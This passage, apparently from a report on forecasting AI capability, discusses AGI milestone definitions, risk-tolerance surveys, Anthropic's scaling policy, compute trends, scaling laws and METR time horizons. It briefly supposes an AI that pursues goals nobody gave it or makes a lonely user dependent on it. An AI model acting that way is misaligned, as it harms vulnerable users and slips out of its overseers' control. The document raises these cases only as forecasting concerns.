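|---|---|---|---|
| "More intelligent than the average person" (2023 British poll) | Unstated | Average person | Unstated |
| "Superhuman AI" (2025 US poll) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Significantly better than the best humans | Unstated |
| AGI (LEAP) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Up to 5 times the cost of human labour |
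| Automated Coder | All coding at a leading AI company | The company's coders, working without AI | 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Coding plus research taste | A staff who are all as skilled as the best researcher | 5% for coding and 1% for research taste |
| TED-AI | 95% of remote jobs in the US, after three months' preparation | Top experts | Half of US AI computing power to do any tenth of those jobs |

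All the defined milestones set a much higher bar than the intelligence of the average person. If someone's limit is AI more intelligent than the average person, AI will have crossed it by the time LEAP's AGI or TED-AI arrives, and probably well before. Forecasts for those two milestones therefore give the latest date for that crossing. "Superhuman AI" in the American poll is a higher bar than TED-AI, because it requires AI to be significantly better than the best humans, while TED-AI need only match top experts.

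A milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, the requirements for a Superhuman AI Researcher included being faster than the best human and cheap enough to run in many copies. The AI Futures Project later dropped a requirement of 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers, so forecasts from before and after that change give dates for different events.

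Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog raised two further objections. One was that "virtually all" is undefined, though the 95% figure for remote jobs largely resolves this. The other was that it's unclear what point the Automated Coder milestone refers to. The formal test is a hypothetical in which a company removes all its human coders, which no company is likely to try, and labour laws make actual layoffs a poor indicator. The reader who raised this suggested watching for when a company's spending on AI reaches some fraction of its payroll. Outsiders could check that more easily, though high spending might also reflect high prices or enthusiasm.

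### What the milestones leave out

Aguirre separates three properties that people often confuse: intelligence (competence at a task), generality (the range of tasks) and autonomy (independence of action). The milestones mainly measure intelligence and generality. They require some autonomy, because replacing a programmer involves working without constant help, and METR's working definition of AGI requires more because it includes complex projects that last months. But none of them distinguishes a system that waits for instructions from one that pursues goals nobody gave it, and many people may care more about that difference than about coding ability.

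The definitions cover persuasion at most indirectly. LEAP's includes every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AGI would have to outsell most salespeople and out-argue most lawyers. But it could still fail at 10% of the tasks in each job, and the definition doesn't test whether an AI can make a lonely user dependent on it, because no job has that task. The Automated Coder definition doesn't measure persuasion, so a system could meet it with almost no persuasive ability or with more than any earlier system.

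The milestones exclude physical work, so forecasters can't use them to estimate when AI will cross the threshold for someone whose limit is a capable household robot. They also leave out effects on relationships, although 68% of LEAP's experts and 67% of the public in the same survey expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

The AI Futures Project chose coding and research taste because they determine how fast AI could improve itself. They are good milestones for forecasting capability over time, C(t), but the project did not choose them by asking the public what level of capability it would accept.

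### Uneven ability

In people, one skill often predicts ability at similar skills, so an employer can learn something about a candidate from an exam with a few dozen questions. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that this doesn't hold for AI. In 2025, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to simple arithmetic problems, such as that some of the kiwis being counted were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

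Hammond wrote in November 2026 that frontier models could make discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. Yet the same year, VentureBeat quoted Stanford researchers as saying that leading models still couldn't reliably tell the time. Performance on ordinary office work falls somewhere between these extremes. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

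AI may therefore have already passed the limit of a mathematician who accepts AI only until it can outdo them at mathematics, but it may not have passed the limit of a colleague who accepts it until it could take over their whole job.

How we combine the abilities also matters. Suppose the average person scores 100 on every ability, and a system scores 180 at mathematics, 110 at persuasion and 70 at telling the time (the scores are invented). Its average is 120, so an index based on averages would rank it above people. A definition that requires it to beat people at everything would rank it below them. LEAP's definition works roughly this way, since a single occupation can keep it from being met. For someone who worries only about AI becoming more persuasive than the average person, the system has already passed the limit. Definitions of AGI tend to depend on when the last important ability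 arrives, whereas a person's unease may begin with the first, so many people's crossing dates will fall before AGI arrives.

Examples of what AI can't do quickly go out of date. In April 2026 The Irish Times reported that leading systems had failed to master any of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's scores came less than five months later, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test set-up (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) found that models now reach the top of tests within months, even though those tests were meant to stay difficult for years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) raised a similar problem in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, noting that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. A milestone that depends on one benchmark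 may therefore become useless before AI has the ability people care about.

### Limits set by risk

Some people would set the threshold by how dangerous AI is, regardless of its capabilities. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed US national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. They asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and what level of catastrophic risk would be worth tolerating for the economic and strategic gains from leading in AI. Of the respondents, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate.

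The survey had 111 respondents, but only 56 gave a concrete answer to both questions, so the 61% represents about 34 people. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), gave the percentage but not the smaller base. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. Because respondents chose ranges, we can't tell whether the 16% thought the risk was above or below their limit, so fewer than half clearly put it above.

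The institute invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues caution that the sample may overrepresent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. Although 87% of the group had served in the US government, its members disagreed widely about the right limit. Thirty-five percent set it below a 1% chance of catastrophe, 12% set it at 20% or higher, and 24% were too uncertain to name one.

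These answers are hard to turn into a crossing date. Respondents estimated the risk over the whole period to 2050, so someone whose estimate exceeds their limit is judging where AI development is heading, and may be quite comfortable with the systems of 2026. The report's discussion blurs this by describing the result as one about risk "right now". Safeguards could also reverse a crossing of this kind. If someone's limit is 1% and they estimate the risk at 3%, safeguards that remove three-quarters of the risk would lower it to 0.75%, back within their limit.

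The respondents agreed much more about uses of AI than about probabilities. Ninety-six percent thought humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 70% backed a ban on autonomous military action. Both are limits on deployment, which a government could breach or respect however capable its AI is.

### A company's limit, written in advance

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July 2026, contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company will consider it met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second case is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

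- Anthropic observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and twice as fast as the best pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

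Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year rather than an 18-fold one. In the policy, Anthropic also warns that this is different from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

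This threshold is far more specific than anything in the polls, but it's less firm than it looks. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it specified that a constant or slowing overall pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on the risk assessments that apply the threshold. An outside reader can reach a different verdict from the same text. In November, Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold had already been crossed, when Anthropic had said only that it might soon be.

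Meeting the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. It calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of Anthropic's own AI work and, in some cases, outside review. The company promises to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge, made in an earlier version of the policy, to pause if capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

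### Can these thresholds stand in for the public's?

Using expert thresholds is defensible because few members of the public could state a limit in terms of tasks, success rates and costs. Similarly, we don't ask airline passengers how much metal fatigue they will tolerate in a wing. About a third of US adults would accept superhuman AI only once it was shown to be safe, so they are already relying on a technical judgement that they can't make themselves. For these people, an independent expert threshold might be close to what they would choose if they had time to study the question.

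But experts and the public expect different things from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public predicted that AI's overall impact on the US over 20 years would be positive, while 58% of experts and 37% of the public predicted that AI would make people better at difficult decisions. People who expect more benefit will probably tolerate more capability, so a threshold set by these experts would tend to be too high for the public. The questions put to experts can also miss the source of people's discomfort. For example, a limit on the probability of 10 million deaths doesn't address someone's worry that AI might take their job or their sense of purpose.

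Company thresholds are a worse substitute, because a company writes and interprets its own limit, can revise it, and would be hurt by a strict one. Some of the practitioners whom Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed suspected AI companies of bending the definition of AGI to attract investment. Anthropic's threshold also concerns the pace of progress at AI companies, while most Britons polled in 2023 were not comfortable even with AI less intelligent than the average person. If a forecaster used Anthropic's threshold as the level these people accept, the forecast date for AI exceeding that level would be years too late.

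So these thresholds are more useful as fixed points on the capability path than as estimates of anyone's acceptable level, A. A pollster could connect the two by describing an Automated Coder or TED-AI in plain words, with examples of what it could and couldn't do, and asking people whether they would be comfortable with it. The 2025 American survey came closest to this by describing expert-level and superhuman AI, but it didn't give respondents a success rate or cost.

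## Why capability is expected to grow steadily

Milestones such as the Automated Coder mark levels of frontier capability, C(t), but they don't show how fast it is growing. The usual argument for steady growth has three steps. First, AI companies use more computation and better methods to build their models each year. Second, both make models better at predicting text, by an amount researchers can estimate in advance. Third, models that predict text better also do better, on average, at most other tasks.

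### What goes into a model

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Most of that growth comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, while AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 1.49× a year since 2023, and the two multiply to roughly 5×.

Developers train a model in two main stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, often ones whose answers a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI used RL to build o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. Its successor, o3, came out four months later with ten times as much RL computation,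 according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*

Better algorithms and better training data let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. Effective compute takes both into account:

effective compute = training computation × efficiency gain

If new methods make training three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁶ operations produces a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 3 × 10²⁶. Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Combined with the 5× growth in computation, effective compute would grow about 50× a year, with a range of 10× to 250×.

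Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and few benchmarks stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones. The most cited estimate, covering 2012 to 2023, was 3× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimated 16× to 60× a year for 2023 to 2025.

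The 50-fold figure describes catch-up progress, so it may overstate the growth of C(t), which is about the most capable systems. Developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. Distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it doesn't help anyone build the first model at a new level.

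Changes in model design don't easily explain even a tenfold gain in training efficiency each year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs, but they came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly gains would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap. Another explanation is that some improvements help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, efficiency has improved partly because training runs have grown, and slower growth in computation would also slow efficiency gains.

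The computation used to run a model is separate from effective compute. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem if its user pays for it to think longer or make several attempts. Capacity for this is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for the underlying computing capacity.

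### From computation to ability

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. The best-known description is the Chinchilla formula, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model was, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other symbols are constants, which the researchers estimated by training many models of different sizes. They found that both exponents, α and β, were roughly 0.3.

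Suppose a developer makes the model ten times as large and trains it on ten times as much text. Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so it rises 100-fold. Each of the two shrinking terms falls by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2, so the avoidable part of the loss halves. Halving it again takes another 100-fold increase, so steady improvement in loss requires exponential growth in inputs. At 5× a year, that increase takes a little under three years. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, it takes about 14 months.

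Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so the argument also needs a link to useful ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, looked for one using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They compared small and large models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same training methods but differ in computation. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with computation in roughly a straight line. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after correcting for some models having too little training data for their size. They don't consider this decisive, because it comes from only two families and the largest models showed some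 levelling off.

Their theory then relates the growth rates:

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training computation + growth in efficiency)

The constant γ measures how strongly time horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also take computation. The growth rate of efficiency then settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of computation, so the growth rate of time horizon is also proportional to that of computation. If computation grew half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

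The theory's most debatable assumption is that computation, rather than the number or skill of researchers, limits the discovery of better algorithms. This assumption rules out AI speeding up progress by doing the research itself.

### Smooth averages and sudden skills

A single skill can appear abruptly even while the underlying model improves gradually. In Aguirre's 20-step task, if a model's reliability at each step rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 1% to 12%, 36% and 82%. Someone who tested only the whole task would see the model go from almost always failing to usually succeeding within a few versions.

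An average over many tasks hides these jumps because they happen at different times. Suppose 100 skills each switch on at a particular level of ability, and those levels are spread evenly over 50 points on some scale. A model that gains 14 points a year picks up 28 skills a year, and its average score climbs in a nearly straight line even though each skill arrives suddenly. Nobody can tell from the average which 28 skills will come next. The average would jump if many skills had nearly the same threshold, so how smoothly it rises depends on the benchmarks covering a wide range of difficulty.

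Epoch AI reports that the frontier of its combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

To put models on a common scale, researchers need a rule connecting ability to test scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard one for its index of mathematical ability, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

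P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. This is a logistic curve. The table sets a to 1 and raises ability by one unit at a time.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Gain from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | – |
| −3 | 5% | 3 points |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
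| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Every step is the same size, but the percentages rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A straight line through the first three percentages would predict growth that is far too slow, and one through the middle percentages would go above 100%.

Gains in a benchmark score p are properly compared in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Going from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.81, so the two are nearly the same amount of progress. Going from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a benchmark score that doubles from 2% to 4% is on course to gain much more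 than another two points.

Calling AI progress "steady" is somewhat circular, because whether it looks steady depends on the scale. Time horizon in hours has grown exponentially, while its logarithm, like ECI, has grown more nearly in a straight line. Neither scale has a natural unit, and a ten-point gain may matter more to the public at some levels than at others.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

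Training time is probably the nearest limit on growth in training computation. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worth their cost. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training computation would then fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4). Companies could make up the difference by using more chips.

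But the supply of chips isn't growing that fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips, they must take a rising share of that supply, which experiments and paying users also need.

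The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and in November 2026 it stood at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that rate, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then. Sites this large take about two years to build, so any larger site due by that date would already have to be under construction. Developers can also spread one training run across several sites, so a run can use more computing capacity than the largest site has.

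Money could limit the growth of AI computing before the end of the decade. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing 4× a year. At that rate it would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year by late 2029. In 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding. OpenAI's own projections, as Whitfill and colleagues used them in 2025, showed the growth of its computation slowing from about 2028.

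It is harder to predict when shortages of power or data will limit growth. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, and the largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt each. Epoch AI nevertheless expects the current trends in scale to continue through 2030. RL training data must include difficult problems with reliable answers, and Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers might struggle to find or generate enough varied ones. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for RL. This spending could mean that the shortage is real or that money can solve it.

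None of these limits would stop progress. If spending on training stopped growing, better chips would still multiply the computation that the same money buys by about 1.49 each year. That is a quarter of the current growth rate on a logarithmic scale, so under Whitfill and colleagues' theory a seven-month doubling time would become about 28 months. They modelled a milder case using OpenAI's projected slowdown, and found that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate the delay was seven years, because more of the progress toward a harder milestone would happen during the slow period. Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind these dates, so the lengths of the delays are more useful than the dates.

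### Was the recent speed a one-off?

Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, but RL may have given AI companies a boost they can't repeat. Ord made this case in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), using charts OpenAI published. Letting o1 think 100 times longer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while training it with 100 times as much RL raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimated that raising the score from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000 times as much RL. The training curve for o3 was consistent with that estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% as RL increased 10,000-fold.

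At first, companies could scale up RL at little extra cost because they had been doing so little of it. In Ord's example, if RL costs 1% as much as pre-training, doing ten times as much raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that cost, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord thought companies were close to that point and would soon be unable to get gains from RL at little extra cost. Epoch AI had already estimated in 2025 that RL might catch up with total training computation within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, which was then growing about 4× a year.

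SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributed 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models to RL and other later training stages applied to a single pre-trained model, GPT-4o. Without the RL, progress over that period might have looked much slower.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts and the slopes come from a handful of points. Methods also improve. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer RL method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each tenfold increase in computation. The article also disputed Ord's conclusion that longer thinking would bring lasting costs. Scoring about 27% on a difficult mathematics benchmark took 43 million word fragments of output in April 2025 and 5 million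 in December. The price per fragment rose, but the total cost still fell by about two-thirds.

Later results have gone against the prediction of a slowdown. When Ord wrote, GPT-5 Pro led the ECI at about 150. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, a gain of 16 points in eleven months, slightly faster than the trend since 2024. This counts against Ord's broader worry that companies may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. Ord could still be right about RL itself, because other improvements may explain the gain. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pre-training, so part of the gain may have come from new pre-trained models, and longer thinking may also have contributed.

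The speed-up may be narrower than the headline numbers suggest. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, and those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve

Nothing grows exponentially forever. An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises towards a ceiling K:

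K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the date of its midpoint and r sets its speed. Long before the midpoint, this is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). When the S-curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it's exactly 5% below the exponential, and at 10% of its ceiling it's 10% below. Noisy measurements of AI capability would easily hide gaps that small, so a good exponential fit to past data doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

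In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. They put its midpoint, after which growth would slow, at 6 June 2025, a date that had already passed. The S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 compared with 340), but the comparison favours the S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise that error, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of time horizon. Squared errors in raw units also depend almost entirely on the few newest models with the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that data alone can't settle the question.

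They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In their main model, capability is roughly the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. As the first levels off, the second drives growth, and the product can look exponential until the last component passes its midpoint. They estimate that the two midpoints fall in November 2024 and June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

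According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next AI model released after Ge and colleagues' analysis had already exceeded the plateau they predicted. The post compares their analysis to years of official forecasts that growth in solar power was about to level off. In late October 2026, Todd still found AI on the faster trend that began in 2024, and in early November Epoch AI described frontier systems as advancing rapidly. The predicted plateau has therefore not appeared so far, though a few months is a short test. Ge and colleagues' general explanation could still be right, because they allowed that a new breakthrough could restart growth. But this makes the explanation hard to refute, since a defender can count any continued progress as a breakthrough.

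If we don't know what drives a trend, the blog post suggests assuming it has a 50% chance of lasting as long again as it already has. In the simplest version of this rule, a trend that is T years old has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least another s years. If we date the current era of AI scaling from 2019, T is about seven, so the chance of at least two more years is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance of at least seven more is 50%. The rule is a reasonable check on claims that a plateau must be imminent, but it's a poor substitute for looking at budgets and chip supply, which forecasters do know something about.

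### Abilities that AI doesn't have yet

According to this theory, loss should fall and average performance should rise as long as effective compute grows. The theory doesn't predict when a particular ability will appear, because its formula doesn't specify how low the loss must be before a model can run a research project or comfort a grieving person. A trend in measured scores can sometimes help predict this, but only when AI is already good enough at the task for its scores to be informative.

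Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways to forecast AI capability. The first is to extrapolate from what AI can do and how fast it has improved. Erdil considers this more reliable for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to forecast from the task's difficulty, judged by the brain's use of resources, the available training data and how hard it is to tell good attempts from bad ones.

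His best evidence is the record of people who extrapolated too narrowly. In 2013, the economists Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what programmers could spell out as rules, but language models soon did much more. A 2016 table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and generating images. A forecaster who projected progress on every task in that table would have missed most of what made AI important by 2025.

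Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows how much computation and data are enough for human-level thought. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about a billion seconds, so learning to the age of 30 takes about 10²⁴ operations. Frontier training runs passed that figure around 2023. On this view, AI developers have enough computation and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

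To estimate how long it might take to find an algorithm for human-level AI, Erdil assumes that evolution's search used at most 10⁴⁵ operations. He puts the total computation spent on AI so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations and expects it to grow about 1,000-fold by the end of the decade. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the fifteen tenfold bands between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, a 1,000-fold increase covers three of them, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, leaving a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more training than any human gets.

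The 10% depends heavily on the assumption that every band is equally likely, which reflects ignorance and isn't based on measurement. The method is more informative about the order in which abilities might arrive. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement but very little time to refine scientific reasoning, so Erdil expects AI to overtake people at science sooner than at physical skills. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that expectation. If it holds, AI will probably cross a limit set at a capable household robot later than one set at an AI scientist, but the method can't put a year on either.

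## Extending benchmark trends

The most direct way to forecast frontier capability, C(t), is to plot some measure of it against time and extend the line. A single benchmark rarely allows this for long because it saturates. Once the best models score close to 100%, the benchmark can't measure further improvement. Choosing a very hard test doesn't solve the problem. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can project the benchmark scores of 2035's models, because tests hard enough to challenge those models don't exist yet. METR and Epoch AI have each built a scale that can outlast any one test. METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and Epoch AI's index links dozens of benchmarks.

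### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a particular kind of program. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests financial trades by a factor of 30.

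The researchers first hired professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, and timed them on the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, if one person took 2 hours and another took 8, the task's length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

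Each AI model then attempted every task about eight times. It worked as an agent, with software that let it run commands and see the results, and a scoring program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

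The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives h × e^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1. A model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete tasks of about three to four hours 80% of the time. With a β of 0.86, its 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, or under five minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

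The last step is to regress the logarithm of the time horizon on each model's release date. If horizons grow exponentially, the points lie along a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. Long tasks in METR's sense resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour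 mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

### How fast time horizons have grown

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, across the models in between. Forecasters used that figure throughout 2025, but it now fits older models better than current ones.

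In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 hardly changed, but recent growth looked much faster.

| Estimate | Models included | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 166–240 |
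| January 2026 revision | Since 2019 | 196 days | – |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| January 2026 revision | Since 2024 | 89 days | – |

Part of the change came from the new tasks rather than from changes in AI. With the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it considers the new suite an improvement.

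Equal multiples of human time may also differ in how hard they are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the flat stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and the reasoning models of early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up.

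It can't account for all of it. In the January revision, o3 had a horizon of about two hours, which is already beyond the flat stretch. Less than a year later, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, which is three more doublings at an average of just under four months each. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a similar figure for the latest data, citing a report in The Information that METR's November 2026 update has horizons doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

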